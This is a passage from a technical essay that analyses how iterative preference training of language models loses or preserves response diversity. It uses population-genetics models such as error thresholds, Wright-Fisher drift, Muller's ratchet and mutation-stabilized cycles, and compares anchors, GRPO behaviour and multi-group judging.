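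The threshold blurs, as the onset of condensation does, when the initial model gives the best response some small probability, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). Bull and colleagues find the same blurring in biology when mutation can recreate the best type. With $\sigma=e$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the best response's share is 5 percent at $a=0.6$, 0.06 percent at the threshold and 0.0004 percent at $a=0.7$, where few users would ever see it.

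A strong anchor can almost erase a response the model has already learned. If a model produces the best response 99 percent of the time and the developer then adds a mixture anchor of 0.7, the share drops to 30 percent after one round and below 1 percent after twelve. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds a similar effect when people's preferences change along with the model. An early advantage can permanently decide the outcome when there is no reference data, but with enough reference data every run ends at the same equilibrium.

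### The crossover for a KL anchor

A KL anchor multiplies the best response's initial odds by $\sigma^{1/a}$ in the long run:

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma^{1/a}.$$

This share has no sharp threshold, but a useful marker is the weight at which it passes one half:

$$a_{1/2}=\frac{\ln\sigma}{\ln\bigl((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\bigr)}.$$

With $\sigma=e$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the crossover is at about 0.07, compared with a threshold of 0.63 for the mixture anchor. The best response's equilibrium shares are:

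| Anchor weight | Mixture anchor | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.07 | 89% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 0.003% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 0.7 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |

The two boundaries mark different events. The mixture anchor's share reaches zero at 0.63, while the KL anchor's share passes one half at 0.07. The mixture anchor's share passes one half at 0.32, which is still more than four times the KL figure.

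At a weight of 0.1, the mixture anchor keeps most of what training found, but the KL anchor suppresses nearly all of it. The mixture anchor replaces the same fraction of the best response in every round, however rare that response was initially. The KL anchor gets stronger as the log-odds move further from their initial value, and the log-odds of a one-in-a-million response have to move a long way before it becomes common. The earlier finding that a weak KL anchor permits more concentration than a weak mixture anchor therefore applies here only at weights below about 0.06.

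The starting probability also explains why KL anchors looked so ineffective in Chen and colleagues' simulations. With four equally likely responses, $\varepsilon$ is one quarter, and for the same $\sigma$ the crossover is at 0.91, so almost any anchor would leave the best response with a majority.

### Longer responses

Because token probabilities multiply, a response's probability usually shrinks exponentially with length. If the initial model gives each token in a response a probability of 0.9, the response's probability is about one in a million at 131 tokens and about one in $10^{23}$ at 500. As the length increases from 131 to 500 tokens, the KL crossover for $\sigma=e$ falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

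Let $h$ be the average of $-\ln$ of the token probabilities, so that $\varepsilon=e^{-hN}$ for a response of $N$ tokens. For small $\varepsilon$, the best response holds a majority under a KL anchor only if

$$N<\frac{\ln\sigma}{a\,h}.$$

This is Eigen's length limit with $ah$ in place of the error rate $u$. The resemblance is odd because a KL anchor is not a form of mutation. The mixture anchor is a form of mutation but has no length limit, since its threshold depends only on $\sigma$. Length still slows training under a mixture anchor. A rare response grows by a factor of at most $\sigma(1-a)$ per round, so with $\sigma=e$ and $a=0.5$, a one-in-a-million response needs about 45 rounds to become common.

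The KL crossover also becomes steeper with length. At 131 tokens, the probability of the best response rises from 1 to 99 percent as the anchor weight falls by half, from 0.108 to 0.054. At 500 tokens, reducing the weight by about one sixth produces the same rise. Eigen's threshold also sharpens with length, and according to *Mutation-Selection Balance*, it is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences.

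These calculations treat the best response as one exact string. If many wordings get the same reward, $\varepsilon$ is their combined probability, which may hardly depend on length. For a maths problem that the initial model solves one time in ten, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the KL crossover for $\sigma=e$ is 0.46, whether the solutions take 50 tokens or 5,000. Length matters more when many steps must all go right. If ten steps each succeed half the time, $\varepsilon$ is about one in a thousand.

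### Is sampling temperature a closer match?

Errors in Eigen's model change single sites, whereas a mixture anchor replaces whole responses. Sampling temperature, $T$, is a closer match in this respect because it acts on one token at a time. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common.

Suppose a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.999, with only one alternative at each position. At $T=1$ it produces the whole response 82 percent of the time. At $T=1.5$ each token's probability falls to 0.990, and the whole response appears only 14 percent of the time. As in Eigen's model, small error rates at each position compound with length. These errors affect the next model only if it is trained to imitate the samples as drawn. A training method that corrects for the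 temperature removes the effect.

Temperature still only partly matches Eigen's error rate. Eigen's rate is constant, but at a given temperature the error rate falls as the model becomes more certain. A wrong token also changes the probabilities of every token after it, whereas Eigen's sites mutate independently. Algebraically, temperature $T$ is a KL anchor applied to each token, with weight $1-1/T$ and a reference that makes all tokens equally likely, so it cannot bring back a token whose probability is exactly zero. An exact counterpart of Eigen's errors would give each token a small, fixed probability of being replaced by a random one.

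Even with errors of that kind, whether a threshold exists would depend on the reward. Eigen's simple case corresponds to an all-or-nothing reward, in which one wrong token reduces the reward as much as a hundred do. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) finds no sharp threshold when each further error lowers log-fitness by the same amount. With a reward that gives partial credit in this way, the best response could become rare while its near variants remained common.

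### Survival of the flattest

When mutation is frequent, a type with lower fitness can displace a fitter one if its mutants lose less fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because, on a plot of fitness against sequence, the winner sits on a broad plateau and the loser on a narrow peak. Tejero and colleagues regard the error threshold as a special case in which the plateau consists of every sequence except the one at the peak.

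Bull and colleagues give an example with two types, of fitness 3 and 2, where the fitter type mutates twice as often. If $\mu$ is the less fit type's mutation rate, their effective fitnesses are $3(1-2\mu)$ and $2(1-\mu)$. These are equal at $\mu=0.25$, and at higher rates the less fit type takes over completely.

Researchers have observed the effect in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* re-examines experiments in which programs adapted to high mutation rates competed with faster-reproducing ones adapted to low rates. As the mutation rate rose, the slower but more robust programs won. Wilke reports that this happened consistently, even in populations of 250. When he wrote in 2005, no experiment had clearly shown the effect in RNA viruses.

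In preference training, the prediction depends on the source of the errors. Suppose a program with fitness 3 fails if any of its 100 tokens is wrong, while a prose answer with fitness 2 has only 20 tokens that matter. If random errors change single tokens, the prose answer wins once the error rate exceeds about 0.5 percent per token. A mixture anchor doesn't give the prose answer this advantage, because it replaces the same share of every response's probability.

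A KL anchor can produce a similar outcome for a different reason. Suppose a narrow answer has fitness 3 and an initial probability of one in a million, while a broad family of answers has fitness 2 and a combined initial probability of one in a hundred. The broad family ends up more probable whenever $a$ is above 0.044, because the initial model already produced it more often, whether or not its variants tolerate errors well.

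The experiments by Ackermann, Gorbatovski, Chen and their colleagues do not test survival of the flattest, because they do not compare responses by how well their near variants score. The gradient regularization that Ackermann and colleagues use against reward hacking is somewhat similar, because it penalizes parameter settings where small changes have large effects. But it uses a penalty to impose flatness among a network's parameters, whereas the biological effect arises from mutation and requires flatness among neighbouring types. A direct test would train models on sampled responses at several temperatures, with rewards that slightly favour a fragile answer over a robust one, and check whether the robust answer takes over as the temperature rises.

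## How much diversity is lost because each round uses a finite sample?

Each round of retraining a model on $n$ of its own responses to a prompt removes, on average, a fraction $1/n$ of its diversity, even if no response is better than any other. The equations so far leave this loss out because they assume the model learns from infinitely many samples. The random change caused by finite sampling, called drift, can determine which of several equally good answers a model keeps.

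### Drift without selection

The standard model of drift is the Wright-Fisher model, after the American geneticist Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher. The population has a fixed size $n$, and each member of a new generation copies a parent drawn at random from the previous one. Several offspring may copy the same parent. If a type has frequency $x$, its frequency in the next generation is still $x$ on average, with variance

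$$\frac{x(1-x)}{n}.$$

Geneticists measure diversity by heterozygosity, the probability that two random draws from the population differ:

$$H=1-\sum_y p(y)^2.$$

Suppose a model produces $n$ responses to a prompt and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Two responses drawn from the new model each copy one of the $n$ samples. With probability $1/n$ they copy the same sample and are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the old model, which differ with the old model's probability $H$. Averaged over many runs, diversity after $t$ rounds is therefore

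$$H_t=H_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t.$$

With 100 samples per round, diversity halves in 69 rounds. With 8, it halves in about five.

In a single run, diversity declines irregularly until one type takes over, which geneticists call fixation. Because a type's average frequency across runs never changes, its chance of taking over equals its starting frequency. With two equally common types, fixation takes about $1.4n$ rounds on average.

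Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a simple kind of text generator follows this model exactly. The generator is a unigram model, which knows only how often each word occurs. In each generation, $M$ words sampled from the current model replace a fraction $f$ of the training text. A word of frequency $x$ keeps that frequency on average, with variance

$$\frac{f^2x(1-x)}{M}.$$

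At $f=1$ this is the Wright-Fisher model. A word with frequency $x$ is missing from a new batch of $M$ words with probability $(1-x)^M$. A word that makes up one in a thousand is missing from 1,000 sampled words 37 percent of the time, and from 5,000 words 0.7 percent of the time. If the batch replaces all the old text, a missing word is lost permanently.

Smaller updates reduce drift if $M$ stays the same. Lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance per update by a factor of 100, but making the same total change takes ten times as many updates, so the total variance falls by a factor of ten. If the batch shrinks in proportion to $f$, replacing the whole text in ten instalments loses as much diversity as replacing it at once. In gradient training, the learning rate corresponds roughly to $f$, and the number of samples per update corresponds to $M$.

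Models that use context can lose diversity without losing any words. Riis trained a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the previous two, then retrained it for ten generations on 120,000 tokens of its own output. Rare combinations of words disappeared, and the model fell back on shorter contexts, which made its prose more generic. In a second version, Riis favoured words that the model could continue from without falling back. The model kept using its full context for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

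### How many fresh samples are enough?

A mixture anchor counteracts drift by adding responses from the initial model. Suppose each round, still without selection, trains on $n$ responses from the current model and $m$ fresh ones from the initial model, for a total of $N=n+m$. Let $H$ be the current model's diversity and $H_{\text{ref}}$ the initial model's.

Two draws from the next model can copy two different inherited samples, which differ with probability $H$. They can also copy two different samples of which at least one is fresh. These differ with average probability $H_{\text{ref}}$, because drift leaves the average frequencies where the initial model put them. Counting the pairs gives

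$$N^2H'=n(n-1)\,H+m(2n+m-1)\,H_{\text{ref}}.$$

At equilibrium $H'=H$, so

$$\frac{H}{H_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{m(2n+m)+n}\approx\frac{2m}{2m+1},$$

where the approximation holds when $m$ is small compared with $n$.

| Fresh samples per round | Diversity kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

The total number of samples, $n$, does not affect how much diversity is preserved. Drift makes a pair identical with probability about $1/n$, while the anchor puts a fresh response into a pair with probability about $2m/n$. A larger training set weakens both effects equally, so their ratio depends only on the number of fresh samples, $m$. Ten fresh samples preserve 95 percent of the diversity whether they make up 5 percent of 200 samples or 0.0005 percent of two million. Conservation biologists use the same arithmetic when they recommend about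 one migrant per generation to keep an isolated population from losing its variation.

The rule describes the long run. Diversity approaches its equilibrium over roughly $N/(2m+1)$ rounds, which is about 10 rounds for 200 samples but 95,000 for two million. A developer with two million samples for a single prompt would therefore lose little diversity to drift over any realistic run, with or without an anchor.

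Heterozygosity is also a poor measure of whether rare responses survive. A response with probability one in 10,000 contributes only about 0.0002 to $H$, so a model can lose it and still keep 95 percent of its heterozygosity. With ten fresh samples per round, the initial model reintroduces the response about once in 1,000 rounds, and drift usually removes it again within a few rounds. A training set of 200 would lack the response about 99 percent of the time.

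A developer needs $1/p$ fresh samples per round to get a response of probability $p$ once on average, or 10,000 samples when $p = 1/10{,}000$. Even then, the response is missing from the fresh samples in 37 percent of rounds, though copies inherited from earlier rounds can make up for its absence. The number of fresh samples needed therefore depends on the probability of the rarest response the developer wants to keep.

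### When does the share matter instead?

The earlier results for a mixture anchor depend on its share, $a$, not on a count. Haldane's formula, the mutation load and the error threshold all assume differences in reward large enough to make drift negligible. A difference $\Delta$ in reward changes the log-odds between two responses by $s=\eta\Delta$ per round, while drift changes them at random by an amount that depends on $n$.

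The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out which of the two prevails. If two responses start out equally common and $s$ is small, the better one takes over with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-ns}}.$$

With 16 samples per round and $\eta=1$, a response whose reward is higher by 0.01 wins 54 percent of the time. An advantage of 0.1 raises that to 83 percent, and an advantage of 0.5 makes the outcome nearly certain. If rounds were exact, any difference in reward would eventually decide the outcome, but with finite samples, differences much smaller than $1/(\eta n)$ have little effect on which response wins.

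Rare responses are more likely to be lost by chance. If a response appears once in a large sample and has an advantage of 0.1, its descendants die out 82 percent of the time. With an advantage of 1, they die out 8 percent of the time. So a large improvement usually spreads after the model produces it once, but the model usually has to produce a small one several times before it spreads.

A single round of preference training can be in both the selection and drift regimes. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers to a maths problem is typically large, so selection controls how often the model is right. Right answers all receive the same reward, so drift controls how many different solutions survive. The anchor's share determines how much accuracy is lost, and the number of fresh samples that are correct determines the diversity among correct answers.

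For example, suppose the initial model is right half the time, selection removes every wrong answer from the inherited samples, and 5 percent of the training data comes fresh from the initial model. The equilibrium is approximately:

| Samples per round | Fresh correct samples | Wrong answers | Diversity kept among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 91% |
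| 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% | 99% |

A developer could filter the fresh samples for correctness to keep the diversity without the wrong answers. But if the initial model is right only one time in ten, finding ten correct samples takes about 100 attempts.

Selection can also strengthen drift by reducing the number of samples that the next model learns from. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in ten and trains on the correct answers among 16 samples. In 33 percent of rounds, exactly one answer is correct, and a model that fitted it exactly would lose every other solution at once. Biologists call this a population bottleneck. Real updates move the model only part of the way toward the selected answers, so the loss is more gradual, but drift should still be strongest on hard problems.

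For a language model, the relevant sample is usually the group of responses to a single prompt. The experiments below use groups of 8 to 64, small enough for drift to matter within an ordinary run. But a network shares parameters across prompts, so what it learns from one prompt may help preserve a solution method on another, and the effective population could be larger than the group.

### Does GRPO drift among correct answers?

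GRPO scores each response by how far its reward is above or below its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. All correct answers in a group therefore get the same score. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that, because this scoring is neutral among correct answers, random sampling eventually leaves only one answer or a small subset.

They derive this randomness as Wright-Fisher noise whose strength is the step size divided by the batch size. By this formula, halving the step size protects diversity as much as doubling the batch size. They ran simulations with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct. With batches of 16, one answer dominated after a median of about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, no answer dominated within 5,000 steps. This fits the theory, which predicts that fixation takes about four times as long with the larger batch.

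The simulations are weaker evidence for drift than they seem. The main update rule listed for GRPO gives every correct answer a score of 1 regardless of what the batch contains, so sampling noise cannot affect it. A second version learns from sampled groups, but it updates the model's logits, the adjustable scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and such updates may not be neutral.

*Rate or Fate?* also likens finite sampling to genetic drift, but finds an additional force that favours common answers. If $y_i$ is answer $i$'s share of all correct answers, then in continuous time

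$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y_i}{y_j}=\kappa\,(y_i-y_j).$$

The factor $\kappa$ is positive as long as the checker is better than chance and some answers are still wrong. For a given positive $\kappa$, the log-ratio grows faster as the lead widens, at a rate of $0.2\kappa$ when the shares are 60 and 40 percent and $0.8\kappa$ when they are 90 and 10 percent.

Each sampled correct answer raises its own logit, so a common answer's logit rises more because it is sampled more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives this feedback loop and argues that it makes collapse inevitable for softmax models trained to maximize average reward. By contrast, an exact KL-penalized round that starts from the current model preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers.

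The claim that GRPO is neutral is correct for exact KL-penalized rounds, but not for plain gradient steps on a table of logits. With plain gradient steps, the balance between two exactly equal answers is unstable, so sampling noise shifts it toward one of them and the feedback loop amplifies the shift.

An experiment by Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, helps to separate the two explanations. Their simulated model chooses among 300 responses, which include two sets of correct answers, called modes, each representing one method of solving a problem. When the modes began equally likely, training with groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples made one more likely than the other, and smaller groups generally produced a larger imbalance. With unlimited samples, the modes stayed equally likely.

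Li and colleagues then tested whether a rare mode recovers. They ran 900 simulations, some with unequal modes, and tracked the first mode in each to fall below one expected sample per group. In 832 runs, a mode did so within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6 percent of those modes returned to that level in the next 200 updates, despite a KL penalty for departing from the initial model. In some settings the smaller mode began at only about 1.5 expected samples per group, so it is less surprising that so many modes fell below one than that so few recovered.

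Li and colleagues attribute the losses to finite sampling, but neutral drift alone should allow far more recoveries. Under neutral drift, a mode's average frequency stays constant, so a mode that has just fallen below a threshold is likely to rise back above it, unless single updates are large enough to take it most of the way to zero. A force that favours the more common mode better explains why the typical mode in these runs fell rapidly toward zero.

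*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to a Pólya urn. In this model, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, so an early lead tends to persist. The comparison explains how chance breaks a tie. If two answers are equally likely, eight samples split evenly only 27 percent of the time. But each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills, so they settle at random values, usually with both colours still present. In contrast, Wright-Fisher drift with a constant step size continues until only one type is left.

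In GRPO, if every response in a group is correct, all the scores are zero and the group does not change the model. At a success rate of 99 percent, 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no wrong answer. Both drift and the feedback loop therefore slow down as the model improves, and a run of limited length can end with several correct answers still in use.

### Muller's ratchet and resetting the reference

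In 1964 Hermann Muller described how irreversible losses accumulate in asexual organisms. Each offspring inherits its parent's harmful mutations and may add new ones. If the few individuals with the fewest mutations leave no offspring by chance, the next-best group becomes the best available. The population cannot recreate what it has lost without recombination or a rare reverse mutation. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because a ratchet turns only one way.

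The ratchet can advance even though selection favours the fittest group. If each offspring acquires $U$ new harmful mutations on average and each mutation reduces fitness by $s$, the fittest group in a population of $n$ has about $n e^{-U/s}$ members. With $n=1{,}000$, $U=0.1$ and $s=0.02$, that is about seven individuals, few enough to be lost by chance.

Preference training has a similar ratchet when developers reset the reference to the current model. A reference copied from a model that has already lost a response cannot restore that response, whereas the initial model can. The parallel extends only to irreversible loss, because an unanchored training round has no equivalent of harmful mutations.

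The formula for fresh samples shows how losses compound when the reference is repeatedly replaced. Suppose each round includes ten fresh samples from the reference and there is no selection. If the initial model remains the reference, diversity stays near 95 percent of its original level. If the developer instead replaces the reference with the current model each time diversity settles, each new reference has about 95 percent of the diversity of the last. After ten replacements, 61 percent of the original diversity remains, and after twenty, 38 percent. Diversity looks stable at every stage, so comparing the model only with its latest reference would hide most of the loss.

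A lost response usually keeps a tiny probability, but training cannot reward it if it never appears in a sample. A KL penalty estimated from the model's own samples also misses responses that never appear in them. Returning to an earlier copy of the model, or to responses stored from it, avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues take the second approach. Before training, they sample 128 answers to each problem from the initial model and store a varied selection of the correct ones. During training, the model imitates a stored answer only if that answer has become less likely than it was initially. This works like immigration from the original population, except that it is limited to correct answers that have become less likely.

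On six maths benchmarks, they compared models with half a billion parameters by their average score on one attempt and by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

| Training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with constant imitation of stored answers | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO with imitation only when needed | 24.9% | 46.9% |

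Imitating stored answers only when needed raised the eight-attempt score by 1.5 points over plain GRPO without lowering the one-attempt score. Constant imitation removed most of GRPO's gain in the one-attempt score, even though every stored answer was correct. Filtering out wrong answers therefore does not prevent an anchor from hurting performance. The model still has to fit the particular stored answers, which can interfere with what it learns from reward.

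## Can several good answers survive selection?

Several good answers can survive if no response is best against every mix of competitors, or if different groups of judges each choose their own winners. If developers combine all judgments into one fixed reward, a single response takes over unless several tie exactly for the highest reward.

### When fitness depends on the rest of the population

Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. *Balancing selection* is any selection that keeps several types in a population. Its simplest form favours whichever type is currently rare. Another form keeps the sickle-cell gene in populations where malaria is common, but it requires individuals with two copies of each gene, so it has no counterpart in preference training.

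When responses are judged in pairs against the model's own responses, a response with an average win rate of $v$ has fitness $e^{\eta v}$, and $v$ depends on how common each response is. With only two responses, this frequency dependence doesn't change the outcome. If judges prefer X to Y 60 percent of the time, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win, X's average win rate is 10 percentage points above Y's at any mix of the two. The log-odds of X therefore rise at a constant rate until X takes over.

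With three or more responses, the gaps in win rate can change, but the best response still wins if preferences are strongly transitive, as Chen and colleagues proved in their theorem on collapse. Several responses can balance one another only if preferences form a cycle.

A group of judges can have cyclic preferences even when each judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

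### Rock, paper, scissors

Chen and colleagues analyse this cycle, in which each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+g$. (They call the margin $a$, but here $a$ is the anchor weight.) In the example, $g$ is one sixth. If the initial model and any fixed opponents are spread evenly over the three responses, a model that gives each response a probability of one third stays at those probabilities.

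Without an anchor, any other mix moves away from that point. Let $u$ be the even distribution, and let all opponents come from the current model. One exact round changes the KL divergence of $u$ from the model by

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\eta v}]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[v].$$

This is positive unless all the responses the model still produces have equal win rates. The model therefore spirals outwards, nearly collapsing onto each response in turn. In practice, finite sampling will probably end the cycle. If C drops out of the samples, A beats B and takes over.

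An anchor can hold the model at one third each. Under the KL anchor that Chen and colleagues study, a small deviation from the fixed point rotates around it, and each round multiplies the square of its size by $(1-a)^2+g^2\eta^2\lambda^2/3$, where $\lambda$ is the share of opponents drawn from the current model. The fixed point is therefore unstable when

$$(1-a)^2+\frac{g^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

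With $g=1/6$, $\eta=1$, $\lambda=1$ and no anchor, a deviation circles the fixed point about every 66 rounds and grows by about 35 percent on each circuit. An anchor weight of 0.005 is enough to stop this growth. At $\eta=5$, the weight must exceed 0.12. Above about $\eta=10.4$, even a full reset to the initial model every round cannot prevent oscillation, because each new model overshoots in response to the previous round's opponents.

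This condition covers only small deviations from the fixed point. For convergence from any starting model, and for any table of preferences $P$, Chen and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

$$a>\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2.$$

The norm on the right is the largest factor by which the table of win-rate margins can stretch a vector. In the example with $\eta=\lambda=1$, the condition requires an anchor weight above 0.14, about 30 times the weight that stabilizes the fixed point. The condition becomes very hard to meet when there are many responses. If judges are unanimous about every pair among 1,000 responses, the norm is at least 15.8, so even a full reset meets the condition only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 0.13.

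Chen and colleagues describe the norm as measuring the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, but it is also large when judges agree. For example, two responses with a 90–10 preference have a norm of 0.4, even though two responses cannot cycle.

They also simulated the 118 cyclic tables from the HelpSteer data and measured how much the probabilities varied over time. On average, the probabilities varied more when the anchor was weaker or $\eta\lambda$ was larger, but the amount differed widely between tables. For one table, they report lasting oscillations with $a=0.55$ and $\eta\lambda=8$, and with $a=0.1$ and $\eta\lambda=0.4$. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4.0, since at 0.4 small deviations from the equilibrium of any four-response table shrink by at least 9 percent per round.

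These simulations provide little evidence about how often real preferences cycle. Fewer than 2 percent of the prompts produced a cyclic table, and comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality made cycles more likely.

### Mutation can stop the cycling

Game theorists had already found that mutation can settle such cycles. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation*, add a mutation term to the replicator equation in continuous time. For a single population it reads

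$$\dot x_i=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)+M\,(c_i-x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the frequency of type $i$, $f_i$ its fitness, $\bar f$ the average fitness and $M$ the mutation rate. The fixed distribution $c$ gives the types that mutants take.

A mixture anchor has the same mathematical form as mutation. When $a$ and $\eta$ are small, a round with this anchor changes each probability by approximately $\eta\,p\,(v-\bar v)+a\,(p_{\text{ref}}-p)$. Dividing this change by $\eta$ gives the equation above, with $c=p_{\text{ref}}$ and $M=a/\eta$.

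In the standard rock-paper-scissors game without mutation, the continuous equation produces closed loops that never approach the balanced point. Bauer and colleagues cite the side-blotched lizard as a natural population with similar cycles. They explain that when several populations compete without mutation, the equation preserves volume after a suitable rescaling, so it cannot draw a whole region of starting points into one mixed equilibrium. Mutation shrinks the volume, which makes convergence possible but does not guarantee it in every game.

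Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, prove convergence for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The KL divergence between the players' strategies and the equilibrium shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to $M$. Their theorem covers a model judged against its own responses, because the two win probabilities in any comparison add up to 1, and two players who start from the same strategy and share a reference stay identical. A mixture anchor with small enough steps should therefore stop the cycling for any fixed table of preferences.

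The new equilibrium generally differs from the original one. At a balanced point without mutation, every response wins half of its comparisons against the model. With mutation, setting the rate of change to zero gives

$$v(i)-\tfrac12=M\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(i)}{p^*(i)}\right).$$

Responses that are more common than they were in the initial model win more than half of their comparisons, and rarer ones win less than half. No response can win more than $50+100M$ percent. Equivalently, Abe and colleagues say that the two players together could gain at most $2M$ by changing strategy.

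Suppose judges prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent, and C to A 60 percent. With an even initial model, the equilibrium is:

| Mutation rate $M$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (balanced point) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 19.6% | 14.7% | 65.7% |
| 0.1 | 40.2% | 15.4% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 36.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |

Stronger mutation speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further toward the initial model. To avoid this tradeoff, Abe and colleagues periodically copy the current strategy into $c$, which is the same operation as refreshing a reference model. In a cyclic game, this is meant to lead to the balanced point. If one response beats all the others, the only equilibrium is that response alone, so the same technique would lead to collapse.

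The players in these proofs know their exact expected payoffs, whereas preference training relies on samples. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) studies players who see only the payoffs of the actions they try. If the learning steps are small enough, the players' strategies follow the mutation equation closely over any fixed period. In games where every starting point leads to the equilibrium, the strategies keep returning close to it, although they may move away in between.

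With large steps, a strong enough mixture anchor that blends last always stabilizes the balanced point when all opponents come from the current model. It multiplies the squared size of a small deviation by $(1-a)^2(1+g^2\eta^2/3)$, which falls to zero as $a$ approaches 1. A strong KL anchor cannot stabilize the balanced point if selection is strong enough.

### Judges who each pick a winner

Several answers can also survive without cycles or an anchor. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study retraining on picked responses when judges belong to groups with different rewards. For each pick, chance decides which group chooses, and group $k$ gets a share $q_k$ of the picks. With unlimited candidates, the update is

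$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\sum_k q_k\,\frac{w_k(y)}{\bar w_k},\qquad w_k(y)=e^{\eta r_k(y)},$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the model's average fitness in the eyes of group $k$. The paper uses $\eta=1$.

Dividing by each group's own average fitness protects rare responses. If a group's favourites become rare, its average fitness falls, and the group concentrates its fixed share of picks on the few favourites that remain. In 1953 the geneticist Howard Levene analysed a similar process in which several habitats favour different types and each contributes a fixed share of the next generation.

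The update has a simple long-run goal. Let

$$F(p)=\sum_k q_k\log\bar w_k.$$

By Jensen's inequality, each round raises $F$ by at least $\mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t)$. If the list of responses is finite and each starts with some probability, training approaches the highest possible $F$, which means it maximizes the product of the groups' average fitnesses, weighted by their shares of the picks. With only one group, all the probability goes to that group's favourite response. When there are several, the product is very low for any model that one group rates very badly, so training tends to keep something each group finds acceptable. Apart from ties, the number of surviving responses cannot exceed the number of groups.

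Consider two responses and two groups with opposite preferences. Each group gives its favourite a reward higher by $\Delta$, and the minority makes a share $q$ of the picks. The minority's favourite survives only if

$$q>\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta\Delta}}.$$

For a minority that makes 30 percent of the picks, its favourite's long-run share is:

| $\eta\Delta$ | Share of the minority's favourite |
|---|---|
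| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 3 | 27.9% |
| 5 | 29.7% |

Stronger selection therefore preserves diversity here, although it speeds up collapse when there is a single reward. When selection is weak, groups often pick responses they like less, and the majority's advantage accumulates.

Falahati and colleagues prove a more general but more conservative result about two sets of near-best responses, one for each group. Both sets keep some probability if each group's share of the picks exceeds a "leakage" factor, which limits how much that group's picks reinforce the other set. In the two-response example with $\eta\Delta=1$, this condition requires a minority of at least 37 percent, although the exact threshold is 27 percent. As the reward gap grows, each set's probability approaches its group's share of the picks. The researchers interpret this limit as a Nash bargain, which divides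 gains by maximizing the weighted product of what each party obtains.

Their proof also assumes that every response outside the two sets loses probability in every round. This is stricter than necessary, because a middling response often gains probability at first, when most alternatives are worse, and disappears later. The assumption also excludes good compromises. Suppose two equal groups each give their own favourite a reward of 3 and the other group's favourite 0. With $\eta=1$, a compromise that both groups score at 2 disappears, although its average reward is higher than either favourite's 1.5. It replaces both favourites only if both groups score it above $\log\frac{e^3+1}{2}$, or about 2.36.

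### Does it work in trained models?

Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with each group favouring one class. They measured diversity by the entropy of the classes the model produced, which would be 2.30 if all ten were equally common. The entropy ended at 0.03 with one group, 1.10 with two equal groups and 1.69 with five. Image quality also improved with the number of groups.

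Diversity survived less well when the groups were unequal. When the minority made 30 percent of the picks, its class almost disappeared and entropy fell to 0.04, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. This contradicts the prediction that each class's share approaches its group's share of the picks, unless the effective gap in reward was below about 0.85.

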